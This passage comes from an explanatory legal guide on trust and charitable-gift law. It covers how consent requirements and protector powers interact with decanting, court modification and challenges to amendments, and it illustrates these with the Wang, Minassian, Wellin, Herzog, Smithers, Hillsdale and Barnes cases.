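The settlor's ability to exclude this route depends on section 105, which lists the rules that a trust document cannot override, including a court's power to modify or end a trust under sections 410 to 416. The Utah Legislature's *Default and mandatory rules* and *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 105* both include this rule. The settlor therefore probably cannot require Orr's consent to a change that needs a court's approval. In Utah, a drafter could argue that the rule protects only the court's power and leaves the settlor free to restrict private agreements.

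A settlor might instead add someone whose consent is needed for a change. The code treats anyone other than a trustee as a beneficiary if they hold a power of appointment, which is a power to choose who receives trust property. If Orr could direct $500 a year to a charity of his choice, he would be a beneficiary and the others would need his consent. But the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes reprints a rule that lets a court approve a change without every beneficiary's consent if those who object are adequately protected. A court could easily protect a $500 payment, so this arrangement would probably delay a change without giving Orr a real veto.

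Once the settlor has died, the beneficiaries can no longer use section 411(a) and must pass the material-purpose test that William Bonardi's family failed. Marsh can make that test harder to pass by declaring that independent consent to changes is a material purpose of her trust. A judge might disagree with that declaration, but would need a reason to do so.

Section 111 of the code allows settlement agreements without a court. The law firm Nixon Peabody says that in Massachusetts the interested parties can correct drafting errors, change who succeeds a trustee, or alter who receives what if a beneficiary falls ill or develops an addiction. All the parties must agree, and the change must not violate a material purpose of the trust.

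The interested people generally include the beneficiaries, and may include the trustee and a living settlor. A protector's position is less clear, because the uniform section defines interested people as those whose consent a binding court-approved settlement would require. Section 105 does not protect these agreements, so the trust document can require Orr's signature on them or prohibit these agreements altogether.

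Florida has a stronger rule for some trusts. Under a statute that PTM Trust and Estate Law reprints, the trustee and all the qualified beneficiaries may modify a trust after the settlor's death if they all agree, even if its terms prohibit amendment. Orr could argue that a consent requirement still applies because it is not literally a prohibition, but a court might well treat the two alike. A settlor who depends on a consent-holder has good reason to choose another state's law.

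### Changes that a court can make

A court can also change a trust even when the beneficiaries disagree. Section 412 lets a court do so if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, a change would further the trust's purposes. The section also lets a court alter administrative terms that have become impracticable or wasteful. Section 415 lets a court correct a mistake in the document, given clear and convincing evidence of what the settlor intended. Neither section requires a protector's consent, and section 105 prevents the settlor from excluding either.

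Orr could not even stop the bank from applying to a court. Under a rule in the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, cited in the comments to the decanting act, a trustee must ask a court to act if it knows, or should know, that changed circumstances justify altering an administrative term and that keeping the term could cause substantial harm.

A drafter can still influence the evidence. Marsh's document can list events she anticipated, such as a niece wanting capital early, or the bank and both nieces finding Orr a nuisance, and record that she wanted his consent to be required even then. It would then be hard to argue that those events were unforeseen.

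A court can use Section 415 to repair a consent clause as well as to weaken it. If a niece claimed that Marsh misunderstood the clause when she signed it, the best evidence against that claim would be a signed explanation and notes from Marsh's lawyer. If the lawyer had instead left out the word "only" by accident, the same notes might persuade a court to insert it.

Some states preserve a broader power for courts. In Maine, a court can do what is "necessary in the interests of justice" whatever the trust provides (Maine Legislature, *Default and mandatory rules*). Colorado's equivalent covers only action "not inconsistent with a settlor's intent", which is safer for a consent clause (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 15-5-105*).

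| Route | Who must agree | Is the protector's consent needed if the document is silent? | What the document can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decanting | The trustee, after notice | No | Forbid it or require consent, in words that expressly cover decanting |
| Settlor and all beneficiaries, section 411(a) | All of them and, in many states, a court | No | Probably nothing where a court must approve; perhaps require consent elsewhere |
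| Beneficiaries without the settlor, section 411(b) | All of them and a court | No | Declare consent a material purpose |
| Settlement agreement, section 111 | Everyone with an interest | Unclear | Require consent or exclude such agreements |
| Florida's agreement after the settlor's death | The trustee and all qualified beneficiaries | No | A ban on amendment fails; a consent requirement may fail too |
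| Unforeseen circumstances, section 412 | A court | No | Record what the settlor foresaw |
| Correcting a mistake, section 415 | A court | No | Preserve evidence of what the settlor intended |

### A silent clause and its repair

Suppose Marsh has died and Orr has refused to lower the age from thirty to twenty-five. Marsh's trust also lets the bank pay a niece capital early for her health or education, so the bank has limited discretion. The trust uses the short consent clause, which does not mention decanting.

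In March the bank sends Orr and the nieces notice that it intends to decant, with copies of both documents. In June it signs a record that adopts the second trust. It does not have to move any money, because the act lets a trustee decant by changing the first trust's terms. The nieces' shares and the age of thirty stay the same, but the clause now reads, "The bank may amend by a signed document." In July the bank amends the age to twenty-five and pays the younger niece her share, which she puts into her friend's restaurant.

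The bank needs both steps because a lower age would give the nieces different interests, which a trustee with limited discretion cannot do by decanting. Orr could have gone to court during the notice period. He could have argued that the bank was defeating one of Marsh's purposes, and that interests which the bank can alter alone are not substantially similar to the old ones. These are good arguments, but the bank could have replied that the second trust saved the cost of a protector, and both nieces would have supported it. A better clause spares him that lawsuit:

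> 1. The bank may amend this trust only with the consent-holder's prior written consent.
> 2. Nobody may use a decanting power, or any other power under the law of any state to distribute capital of this trust to another trust or to modify this trust, without the consent-holder's prior written consent.
> 3. Nobody may use such a power to remove or weaken this clause or the consent-holder's office, even with consent. Any trust that receives property by decanting from this one must contain this clause.
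> 4. The consent-holder must agree in writing before the trustee combines this trust with another or moves it to another state. No settlement agreement may change this trust's terms unless the consent-holder signs it.
> 5. Independent consent to changes is a material purpose of this trust. I expect my nieces to want their capital early, and I know that a consent-holder costs money, but I still want consent to be necessary.
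> 6. Anyone who asks a court to change this trust must notify the consent-holder, who may oppose the request at the trust's expense.

The June decanting now fails, because the second paragraph uses the language of section 15 and Orr has not consented. The third paragraph also prevents Orr himself from approving a second trust without a consent-holder. If the bank left the clause out, section 22 should restore at least the limits on decanting. A later trustee would also struggle to rely on the altered terms, since the act protects only reasonable reliance on an earlier decanting.

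The third paragraph could cause trouble if the office became unworkable, perhaps because nobody suitable would accept it. The bank could then ask a court for help under section 412. Marsh cannot exclude the court's power under that section, and here it would also protect her nieces from a problem in her drafting.

The bank's power to pay capital also needs limits. Marsh's trust allows such payments only for health and education, so a restaurant does not qualify. If Marsh had let the bank pay capital whenever it thought best, the bank could have given the younger niece her whole share directly, without amending or decanting the trust. A settlor who wants to give a trustee that freedom should require the consent-holder's approval for large payments, as the X family's deeds do for payments of capital.

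## Challenging a change in court

Marsh's repaired clause bars the bank from decanting without Orr's consent, but the bank might do it anyway and pay the younger niece her share. Someone would then have to ask a court to undo the change. The simplest complaint is that Orr never consented. A change can be wrong even if he consented, for instance because the bank used its power for a purpose Marsh never intended.

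### When consent is missing

A void change never had any legal effect. A voidable change is effective until a court sets it aside, and the court may decline to do so. If a trust allows amendments only with consent, an amendment without consent falls outside the power to amend, so courts generally treat it as void.

Whether a change is void or voidable affects how long a claimant can wait to challenge it. A claimant may lose a challenge to a voidable change by delaying or by accepting benefits under it. A void change does not become valid over time, but a time limit may still bar a claim for money against the trustee.

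It also affects later approval, as the Rosner family found. In 1947 Anna and Leo Rosner created three irrevocable trusts, for Anna and for their daughters Mildred and June. New York law let them amend the trusts only with the written consent of everyone with an interest in them. In 1951 the parents and daughters signed a document that allowed Leo, the trustee, to appoint new trustees on his own. June was under twenty-one and Mildred's daughter Stacy was two, so neither could validly consent. Leo used the new power in 1963 to make Anna and Mildred trustees. He died in 1977, and June later went to court.

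Stacy, by then an adult, approved the 1951 document in 1980, and the trial judge held that her approval applied retroactively from 1951. Sandler, writing for a unanimous appeal court in 1982, disagreed. June's three children had been born between 1953 and 1957, and each was entitled from birth to the trust terms lawfully in force at the time. Stacy could not take that right from them by approving the change decades later. The 1951 document and every appointment Leo had made under it were invalid, and a court had to choose new trustees.

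Sandler did not discuss what Anna and Mildred had done during their years in office. Under general trust law, someone who pays a fair price for trust property without knowing of any defect can usually keep it, while someone who received it as a gift usually cannot. If Marsh's bank paid the younger niece under a void amendment, she would probably have to return the money or the bank would have to replace it. The friend who sold her a stake in the restaurant without knowing about the trust could probably keep the money she paid.

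The same rules can invalidate a consent requirement that someone adds later. Minnie Young created an irrevocable trust in July 1930 and kept no power to amend it. Six months later she and the trustees signed a second version, under which the trustees needed her son Lewis's approval to buy or sell investments. None of the beneficiaries had consented in writing, and Lewis's only child, Edith, was eleven. When the trustee and Lewis disagreed about investments, the trustee asked a court whether the second version was valid. Edith came of age during the lawsuit, and in 1940 she, her father and her aunt approved the second version.

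A New York appeal court, in an opinion by Johnston with one judge dissenting, held that their approval was not enough because Lewis might have more children, who would also have an interest in the trust and could not yet consent. Lewis therefore had no veto. A settlor who wants a consent clause should put it in the trust from the start or reserve a clear power to add it.

### Uninformed and implied consent

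A trustee may argue that a consent-holder approved a change after it was made, by signing something or by going along with it. Sandler applied a demanding test from an earlier New York decision. To show that a beneficiary ratified the trustee's act, the trustee must prove that she knew all the material facts, understood the legal effect of approving it, and knew that she had a right to reject it.

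June had signed agreements in 1963, 1966 and 1973 whose opening recitals mentioned the 1951 change. Sandler doubted that signing them amounted to approval but did not have to decide, because any approval would have come after June's children were born.

The test protects beneficiaries from trustees, and a court might be less protective of a professional consent-holder. Suppose the bank lowers the age at which the nieces are paid without asking Orr, then sends him yearly accounts that show the payment, and he files them without comment. If he did not know the bank needed his consent, he has a good argument that he never gave it. If he is an experienced trust lawyer who read every page, his silence is harder to explain. Marsh's draft avoids this dispute because Orr can consent only by signing the full text of a change in advance.

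### A power used for the wrong purpose

Two brothers, YC and YT Wang, built the Formosa Plastics Group into one of the largest businesses in Taiwan. On 10 May 2001 they had two Bermuda trusts set up. Despite its name, the Wang Family Trust was a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no individual beneficiaries. It was meant to keep the company growing and to help people in need. The Global Resource Trust was for the brothers' children and other descendants. It held company shares worth about $90 million, while the purpose trust held about $567 million.

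The family trust's deed let the trustee add "any person or class or description of persons" as a beneficiary and exclude anyone already included. In September 2005 the trustee added the purpose trust's trustee as a beneficiary, excluded every descendant of the brothers, transferred the whole fund to the purpose trust and closed the family trust. Four of the five directors who signed were children of the brothers and gave up their interests by doing so. The brothers had decided to keep large personal shareholdings, which their children would inherit, and no longer saw a need for a family trust. The trustee did not ask a court to approve this momentous step.

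Winston Wong, YC's eldest son, sued in February 2018. The judge, Kawaley, held that the 2005 change was void. Bermuda's Court of Appeal reversed him, but the Privy Council unanimously restored the result in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (Richards, 2022).

Richards first considered the scope of the power, meaning what its words allowed. The change was within that scope because the deed defined "person" to include anyone acting in a fiduciary capacity, which covered the trustee of a purpose trust.

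He then applied the proper purpose rule, under which a fiduciary misuses a power by exercising it for a purpose other than the one the settlor gave it for. The court decides, as a question of fact, what the trustee was actually trying to do, then compares this with the purpose the power had when the trust was made. Good faith is no defence. Older cases called this "fraud on a power", but Richards saw much to be said for dropping that phrase, because the misuse need not be dishonest.

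The purpose trust's trustee, Grand View, argued that a power granted in such broad words must have a broad purpose. The deed described the trustee's discretion as "absolute and unfettered", and the trust could last a hundred years. Grand View said the power existed to let the trustee respond to whatever the brothers wanted, or would have wanted.

Richards answered that broad wording is only part of the evidence of a power's purpose. The deed named only the brothers' descendants as beneficiaries and gave them whatever remained after a hundred years. The brothers had also divided the shares between two separate trusts on the same day, giving the larger part to the purpose trust. Nothing suggested that the trustee could later merge the two.

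There was also a sensible, narrower reason to word the power broadly, since the trustee might want to add a descendant's husband, a stepchild, or a charity to which a descendant felt a moral obligation. Richards concluded that the power existed to further the interests of one or more of the beneficiaries, and that removing all of them did not do that. The trustee could consider the brothers' later wishes when using its powers, but those wishes could not change the purpose of the powers.

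Wong's side asked for a firmer rule that no amendment can destroy the basic character, or "substratum", of a trust. Another family member proposed that trustees must use their powers for the existing beneficiaries unless the deed expressly provides otherwise. Richards rejected both rules because a settlor may intend a power to allow fundamental change. But he accepted that there is "no doubt a strong presumption" that a power to amend a trust is not for altering its purpose.

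A consent-holder's signature would probably not have made the 2005 change valid, because the trustee would still have used its own power for the wrong purpose. The ruling therefore gives some protection against a careless or captured consent-holder. But an improper purpose is a weaker ground for challenge than a missing consent, because the change is less certain to be void. Richards noted that it is still debated whether an improper purpose makes an act void or voidable, and did not settle the question because the parties agreed that this act was void. If it had been only voidable, Grand View could have argued that Wong had waited too long, because more than twelve years had passed.

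Under English law, since the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Pitt v Holt*, a decision that trustees make within their powers but without adequate thought is voidable. New Hampshire's courts were stricter and treated the careless decanting there as void.

### An amendment in the middle of a lawsuit

Zaven Minassian's trust supported his wife, Paula, for her life and left what remained to his children. After he died in 2010, the children sued her as trustee for mismanaging it. She replied that they were not beneficiaries of her trust, because it would end at her death and a new trust would then begin for them. A Florida trial judge found the trust's wording unclear and let the case continue.

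Paula then appointed a protector, as the trust allowed, choosing the lawyer who had drafted it. He rewrote the disputed article to state that a new trust would begin when she died. The trial judge struck down his amendment, but a Florida appeal court reversed that decision in *Paula Minassian v. Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian* (Warner, 2014).

The trust let a protector amend it to correct ambiguities or drafting errors, provided the amendment benefited the beneficiaries as a group or furthered Zaven's probable wishes. Warner found the trust ambiguous because it ended Paula's trust at her death but described what the children would then receive as "shares". The protector testified that Zaven had wanted separate trusts and had expected his children to bring a challenge like this one. Warner held that Zaven had chosen a protector, not a court, to resolve such ambiguities.

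This case differs from the Wang case mainly in the purpose of the power. Zaven's trust stated the purpose of the protector's power, and the amendment arguably served it. The Wang deed stated no purpose for the power to add and exclude people, and the trustee's change defeated the purpose the court inferred. The evidence also differed, since the protector described what Zaven wanted when he signed, whereas the Wang brothers changed their minds four years after creating their trust. The amendment also preserved the Minassian children's claim to the remaining money, while the Wang descendants lost everything.

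Warner did not examine the protector's motives, though there was reason to. The children were suing the trustee who had chosen him, and his amendment supported her defence. The firm that had prepared the trust also represented her in the appeal. Under Richards's approach, a court would have asked whether he was trying to clarify the wording or to end the lawsuit. If he was trying to end the lawsuit, the amendment might have failed.

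The amendment did not end the lawsuit. Taylor (2018) held in *Rachins v. Minassian* that the children were beneficiaries of Paula's trust after all and could challenge how she had run it.

Pressure on the settlor can also undermine a protector's act. Fleming & Curti's *Trust Protector's Amendment Challenged By Beneficiaries* (2021), a law firm's account of an Arizona appeal, describes how Austin Bates made his trust irrevocable because he feared pressure from the women in his life. His lawyer, as protector, could change the beneficiaries. Within six months the lawyer had signed an amendment that put the whole estate in trust for Bates's new wife for her life. Bates's former wife and daughters said the new wife had pressured Bates to request it.

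The trial judge thought this irrelevant because the lawyer had made the change. Two of the three appeal judges held that the family could win if they proved that she had unduly influenced Bates and that the lawyer had simply done as Bates asked. The third would have required them to prove that she had unduly influenced the lawyer. Under the majority's view, Orr's signature would not protect a change that Reed had extracted from Marsh unless Orr had used his own judgement.

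### Who can sue

Beneficiaries have the clearest right to challenge a change, but they may not want to. Marsh's nieces both wanted their capital early, and neither is likely to sue the bank for agreeing. Even beneficiaries who want to sue may be unable to bring claims against third parties. Lathrop GPM's *South Dakota Supreme Court Limits Ability of Trust Beneficiaries to Sue* reports a 2021 case in which beneficiaries could not sue a third party on the trust's behalf, because normally only trustees can.

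Trustees can ask a court whether a change is valid, as Minnie Young's trustee did. The court may refuse to help a trustee who took part in the wrong, as happened to the trustees of Niki and Darren's trust. A replacement trustee usually doesn't have this problem.

What a settlor can do depends on whether she can revoke the trust. While Marsh can revoke hers, she can complain or change the terms again with Orr's consent. Once a settlor has given up control and has no interest left in the trust, she may have no claim, as happened to Suzanne Ron. Different rules can apply to donors to charity. After a settlor dies, the beneficiaries may be able to sue for wrongs done to her. The California Supreme Court allowed this in *Estate of Giraldin* because a trustee's breach of duty to the settlor can reduce what the beneficiaries receive. If the bank accepted Reed's page without Orr's consent while Marsh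 was alive, the nieces could rely on that reasoning in California after she died.

A consent-holder may be the only person who wants to defend the terms, so it matters whether he can sue in his own name. A federal court in South Carolina considered this question in a case about a trust that Keith Wellin had created for his three children in 2009, under South Dakota law. In November 2013 Wellin appointed a lawyer, Lester Schwartz, as protector. The next month the children, who were also trustees, had a family partnership sell its assets. They set aside about $50 million to repay their father and divided the other $95 million among themselves, saying that the trust would otherwise have faced a $40 million tax bill. Schwartz sued to recover the money and remove them as trustees.

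In April 2014, Judge David Norton of the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina held in *Schwartz v. Wellin et al* that Schwartz could not be the plaintiff, because only a "real party in interest" can sue. Federal procedure lets a trustee or "a party authorized by statute" sue for someone else's benefit, but neither the federal list nor South Dakota's mentions protectors, and Schwartz had not shown that he had personally suffered any injury. On the day he was appointed, Schwartz had amended the trust to let the protector conduct certain lawsuits, but Norton held that courts decide who is a proper plaintiff, regardless of what private parties write. The April order also held the amendment invalid, but in December Norton (2014) withdrew that part as unnecessary.

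Schwartz also asked for a guardian to represent descendants not yet born. Norton refused, because Wellin's adult grandchildren had the same interest and had chosen not to sue their parents.

The lawsuit survived because Schwartz already had the power to appoint trustees. He appointed Larry McDevitt, and in October Norton accepted McDevitt as plaintiff. The children had tried to dismiss Schwartz three days before that appointment, but the dismissal failed because the trust provided that "There shall always be a Trust Protector" and they named no successor for nearly three months.

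The children tried again to remove Schwartz after their father died, this time naming a successor at once. But Schwartz had also rewritten the removal rules, so the children had to wait until at least November 2018 and then persuade a panel of three independent trust lawyers. Norton (2015), in *Schwartz v. Wellin et al*, upheld the new rules, abandoning his earlier view that a protector could not enlarge his own powers. He noted that Wellin could have removed Schwartz in the ten months before his death, and that a court could still remove a protector who neglected his duties. Even so, it is unwise to let a protector write the rules for his own removal.

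The Wellin decision is one federal trial court's reading of South Dakota law, and Schwartz was suing over money the trust had lost. If the bank ignored Orr's veto, Orr could argue that it had violated a right of his office, which is closer to a personal injury. Norton did not consider that argument, so someone drafting a trust should not depend on it. The Uniform Directed Trust Act may help in states that have adopted it, because its drafters expected some outsiders to have the power to sue on a trust's behalf.

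### Remedies and costs

A declaration is often enough when consent was missing, because the court only has to state that the old terms still apply. An injunction, an order that forbids or requires an act, is most useful before the money is transferred. In the Wellin case, Schwartz sued on 17 December 2013, eleven days after the sale. He got a temporary order in state court, but in January Norton refused to extend it.

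If property has already left the trust, the claimant can ask for it back. Winston Wong asked the court to declare that Grand View held the transferred assets for the family trust and to order an account of everything it had done with them. Getting the property itself back can be worth much more than repayment of its old value. In Wong's case, the shares had grown from $90 million to about $560 million by the time of the appeal in Bermuda. Recovering the property can also spare the claimant from proving what a better trustee would have done, which Robert McLean's mother failed to prove when she lost her case. A court can also replace a trustee who refuses to cooperate.

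Courts differ on who pays the legal costs of a challenge. Sandler ordered the trust to pay the costs of every party who had filed a brief. Johnston struck out payments of $1,000 each from the Young trust to the lawyers for Lewis and his sister, and made Lewis and his sister pay the costs of the appeal personally. A South Carolina court made one party pay the others' legal fees, according to the *South Carolina Law Review* article *Attorneys Fees in Judicial Proceedings Involving Trusts Estates and Protected Persons*. An unpaid friend like Orr may reasonably decline to defend a veto because of the risk of having to pay such costs.

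### What the document needs

For the consent-holder to be able to defend a veto, the document should provide that:

1. A change without the required consent is void from the start, and neither conduct nor later approval can validate it.
2. The power to amend and the consent requirement each have a stated purpose, so that a court need not infer one.
3. The trustee must give the consent-holder the full text and wait a fixed period before acting on any change, even one it believes needs no consent. This leaves time to seek an injunction.
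4. The trustee owes the duty to obtain consent to the consent-holder as well as to the beneficiaries, and the consent-holder may sue in her own name to enforce it. Where possible, the settlor should choose the law of a state whose statutes let a protector sue.
5. If a court will not hear the consent-holder, she may appoint an independent trustee whose only power is to sue over a breach of the consent clause.
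6. Nobody may remove the consent-holder because of a refusal or a lawsuit, and any removal takes effect only when an independent successor accepts the office.
7. The trust pays the consent-holder's reasonable legal costs as they arise, whether she wins or loses, unless a court finds that she acted in bad faith. The trustee cannot withhold payment while it is her opponent.
8. The trustee must recover anything it paid out under an invalid change, and may deduct it from the recipient's future share.

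## Requiring consent to change a charitable gift

Suppose Helen Marsh also leaves $500,000 to a local college for nursing scholarships. This is a restricted gift, which a charity may use only for the purpose the donor set. If the college spends the money on a car park, no student has the kind of claim that Marsh's nieces have against the bank, because no student was legally entitled to a share. The gift is a promise to the public, which has no obvious way to enforce it. A rule about who must agree to a change therefore depends heavily on whether anyone outside the college is watching and can go to court.

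### Who may relax a restriction

Every state except Pennsylvania has adopted some form of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, according to Nonprofit Issues' *May donor change restrictions on charitable gift?*. This model statute of 2006 covers money that charities hold for their own work. Section 6 provides four ways to relax a restriction:

- **The donor agrees** in writing or another lasting record. The new use must still be one of the charity's own charitable purposes. Neither a court nor the attorney general has to approve.
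- **A court changes a rule about managing or investing the fund** because the rule has become impracticable or wasteful or impairs the fund's management, or because a change would further the fund's purposes in circumstances the donor did not anticipate.
- **A court changes the purpose or a limit on use** because it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The new terms must fit the charitable purposes in the gift document.
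- **The charity acts alone** on the same grounds, if the fund is worth less than $25,000 and is more than twenty years old, and the new use fits those purposes. It must first notify the attorney general and wait sixty days.

A charity that asks a court to change a gift's terms must notify the attorney general, who has a right to be heard. The uniform text gives the donor no such right. The donor's consent is an alternative to a court order, so if she refuses, the charity can still ask the court to approve the change. John Martin's trust similarly required a lawyer's signature on amendments but did not make that method of amendment exclusive.

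Some states have changed the rule for small funds, though the West Virginia Legislature kept the uniform figures. The North Carolina General Assembly raised the limit to $100,000, cut the minimum age to ten years and let the attorney general contest the change in court. California also uses $100,000 but keeps the twenty years, and the text that FindLaw reprints requires the charity to notify the donor too. Under the Maine Legislature's *Release or modification of restrictions on management, investment or purpose*, a charity can still go to court if the attorney general objects. The Hawaii State Legislature added a true consent rule, under which a charity may modify the terms of any fund under $250,000, whatever its age, if the attorney general agrees.

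In the Indiana version that Counsel Stack reprints, a donor can also give up her say over later changes by consenting to them in advance. A charity could put that consent in its standard gift form, and a donor who signed without noticing it would have given the kind of general waiver that weakens the X family's veto.

The court's power over purposes is a statutory form of cy-près (from an old French phrase for "as near as possible"), which lets a court redirect a charitable gift when its original purpose can no longer sensibly be carried out. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* describes a Missouri example. A donor left money to his nieces and nephews for their lives, and then to a fund at Washington University's dental school. By the time they had all died, neither the fund nor the school existed. The court let the university have the money for dental education. Cy-près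 does not require the donor's consent, and a consent clause probably cannot exclude it.

### A right to consent without a right to sue

In 1986 the Carl J. Herzog Foundation agreed to match up to $250,000 that the University of Bridgeport raised for scholarships in medical subjects. The university raised the money, the foundation paid in full, and nursing students received the grants. The university closed its nursing school in June 1991. The foundation alleged that the university had then mixed the fund with its general money, and asked a court to restore the fund or send it to another local foundation that would honour the terms.

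Connecticut had adopted an earlier model act, which let a charity release a restriction with the donor's written consent. An appeal court thought it would be anomalous to require that consent but not let the donor sue when the charity acted without it. The state's Supreme Court reversed in 1997 in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (reprinted by FindLaw). It reasoned that the consent rule existed to help charities escape outdated restrictions without a lawsuit, and that letting donors sue would defeat that aim. The model act's drafters had also written that "The donor has no right to enforce the restriction". They wanted to protect donors' tax deductions, which federal law denies to people who keep control over what they give.

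The dissent accused the majority of letting a university double-cross a donor with impunity unless an elected attorney general intervened, which is a fair description of the result. The foundation had an interest in being asked for its consent but no remedy if it wasn't. A drafter who creates a consent requirement has to separately create the right to enforce it.

The court started from an old rule that only the attorney general can enforce a completed charitable gift. Missouri judges have said the rule protects charities from frequent and poorly investigated lawsuits. The rule has exceptions for a co-trustee, for someone with a special interest in the gift, and for a donor who kept a property right, such as a right to take the gift back if the charity breaks its terms. Having known the donor or attended the institution is not enough to sue. When Yale planned to demolish much of its divinity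 school, none of the people who challenged the plan, who included a donor's heir, alumni and students, had standing to sue.

Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code relaxes the rule by letting the settlor of a charitable trust sue to enforce the trust. In Missouri, Edwin and Karl Hardt, as executors of an estate, gave the Vitae Foundation more than $4.2 million in 2001 for anti-abortion advertising in ten named media markets. The foundation's president signed a letter agreeing to the terms. The Hardts later alleged that nearly half of the money spent went to administration. CALI reports that the court dismissed their case because they had made an outright gift to a charitable corporation. Section 405(c) covered only trusts, and the institutional funds act left enforcement to the attorney general, whom the Hardts had apparently never contacted. If they had made the gift in trust, they would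 have had a much better argument that they could sue.

New York's courts have been more generous. Between 1971 and 1983, R. Brinkley Smithers gave $10 million to St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital for an alcoholism treatment centre. He paid in instalments, and held some back until he was satisfied that the hospital was keeping to his terms. According to Quimbee's *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, after he died in 1994, his widow Adele's accountants found that the hospital had been moving the gift into its general fund as "loans". She told the attorney general, who made the hospital return the money but accepted its plan to sell the centre's building, which brought in $15 million, and pay $1 million of the proceeds to the centre.

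Adele Smithers sued both the hospital and the attorney general on behalf of the estate. In *Smithers v. St. Luke's Hosp* (2001), the New York Appellate Division ruled three to one that the estate could sue. The majority thought a donor was better placed than the attorney general to watch over the gift. The hospital settled in 2003. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *N.Y. Hospital Settles Case Filed by Donor’s Widow* (2003) reports that the hospital agreed to pay nearly $6 million to a separate charity for a new treatment centre and to return the rest of the sale proceeds to the Smithers fund.

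The result depended on a widow who was willing to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars without knowing whether she would recover any of it. The ruling is also only one state's law, and the Missouri court declined to follow it in the Hardts' case. Smithers had not needed a court while he was alive, because the hospital still wanted his next payment. A donor who pays in stages can enforce her terms this way until she makes the last payment.

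### A rival college as watchdog

Sherlock Hibbs, an investment banker who graduated from the University of Missouri in 1926, admired the Austrian School of economics, which favours free markets and limited government. When he died in 2002, his will left the university $5 million for its business school. Three chairs received $1.1 million each, and three professorships shared the other $1.7 million. Every holder had to be "a dedicated and articulate disciple" of the Austrian School as Ludwig von Mises had taught it. Hibbs did not rely on the attorney general or his heirs to enforce this requirement.

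Hibbs named Hillsdale College in Michigan, which shared his views, to check that the university complied. Every four years the university had to send Hillsdale each professor's name and qualifications and certify that the professor met the test. Failure to do so promptly would create a legal presumption that the balance of that fund should go to Hillsdale. If a post stayed vacant for five years, the balance had to go to Hillsdale. A term that passes a gift to someone else if its conditions are broken is called a gift-over. In The Hillsdale Collegian's *Hillsdale settles with Mizzou*, Hillsdale's president, Larry Arnn, said he had tried to talk Hibbs out of the plan because he thought the university would never comply.

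The university took the money and filled the posts. *Respondent's Brief* (Herzog, Nixon and Palazzolo, 2019), written by Hillsdale's lawyers, quotes internal emails about how it did so. The provost had worried about being "held hostage by a particular ideology". The business school's dean wrote that the school had concentrated on "some Austrian tenets" compatible with what it already taught. Another email reminded the professors that everyone wanted the certifications to get past the university's governing board and Hillsdale without publicity or a challenge. Hillsdale's lawyers chose these extracts, and the university maintained that it had spent $4.4 million on professorships that served Hibbs's aim of teaching free-market economics (Pettus, *MU and Hillsdale College split endowment in settlement*).

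Hillsdale sued in St. Louis County in 2017, fifteen years after Hibbs's death. It eventually described its claims as breach of contract, which would have allowed the case to stay there. The university wanted the case moved to Boone County, where it has its main campus. In *State ex rel. Board of Curators of the University of Missouri* (2019), the Supreme Court of Missouri held that the gift was a trust, because the will left the money to the university's board "as trustees, in trust". A special rule on trust cases therefore sent the dispute to Boone County. After two years, the courts had settled only where to hear the case.

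The parties settled in December 2019, when the endowment was worth about $9.2 million. Hillsdale received almost $4.7 million and gave up its oversight. The university kept the rest and asked the probate court to change the will's terms to match the settlement. The university no longer had to appoint Austrian economists, but it still had to hire supporters of free markets. It also agreed to hold a symposium on Austrian economics every two years and to pay Hillsdale $15,000 if it spent less than that on the event. The university's spokesman said in a news release quoted by the Associated Press (2019) that the two sides "agreed to disagree" about what Hibbs had required. *Litigating Donor Intent*, an analysis by the law firm Foley, points out that no court ever decided the question.

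The gift-over gave Hillsdale an incentive to watch how the gift was used, and a claim to the money that an ordinary donor's heirs would have lacked. Hillsdale spent years on the case, but the gift-over also gave it a reason to settle. Its general counsel said that Arnn accepted the settlement once the offer came close to the size of the original gift. Each college got several million dollars, and the six posts Hibbs had funded for Austrian economists disappeared.

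Two other terms weakened the plan. The university certified its own compliance, so Hillsdale had to investigate to learn that the certificates were unreliable. Hillsdale could also object only after the university had appointed a professor. A right to approve each appointee in advance would have exposed the disagreement in the first year. The university might then have refused the gift, as another institution named in Hibbs's will refused its own bequest, and the money could have gone to a college that wanted to teach Austrian economics.

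### A founder's ban, and a court that lifted it

Albert Barnes, a Philadelphia chemist and businessman, created the Barnes Foundation in 1922 and gave it his art collection. Quimbee's *The Barnes Foundation, a Corporation* records that he also gave it $6 million and wrote the terms of the gift into its bylaws. After his death the paintings had to stay exactly where he had hung them, in a gallery in the suburb of Merion. He died in 1951, and the endowment had run out by 2002.

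That autumn the foundation's board asked a Pennsylvania court for permission to appoint more trustees and move the collection to central Philadelphia. Three local foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if it moved. Judge Stanley Ott agreed in December 2004. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004), he accepted that the gallery needed a more accessible home to avoid going broke. Ott used the doctrine of deviation, under which a court may change the means a donor prescribed if following them would defeat the donor's purpose. Under cy-près, by contrast, a court changes the purpose itself. Ott kept Barnes's purpose of teaching people about art and set aside his instructions about where to do it.

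The ruling is open to criticism because the promised money depended on the move. The foundation was short of funds, but the new donors had made it much cheaper to break Barnes's terms than to keep them. A charity that wants to escape a restriction can sometimes find a benefactor who will pay only if it does. A court then has to decide, mostly on evidence from the side that wants the change, whether the restriction is unworkable or has only become expensive.

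Barnes had given an outside institution, the state-run Lincoln University, the power to select the foundation's trustees, but no power over changes to the terms. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage* reports that Lincoln's board had come to support the change, and predicted that this would help persuade the court. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move* (2008) reports that Ott ruled that neither a citizens' group nor the county government had legal standing to reopen the case. He refused again to reopen it in 2011, after opponents relied on a documentary film to argue that the attorney general had not been neutral. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reports that he then ordered them to pay the foundation $40,000 in costs.

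In July 2023 the same court loosened the restrictions further, letting the foundation lend some works and temporarily move others within its building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023).

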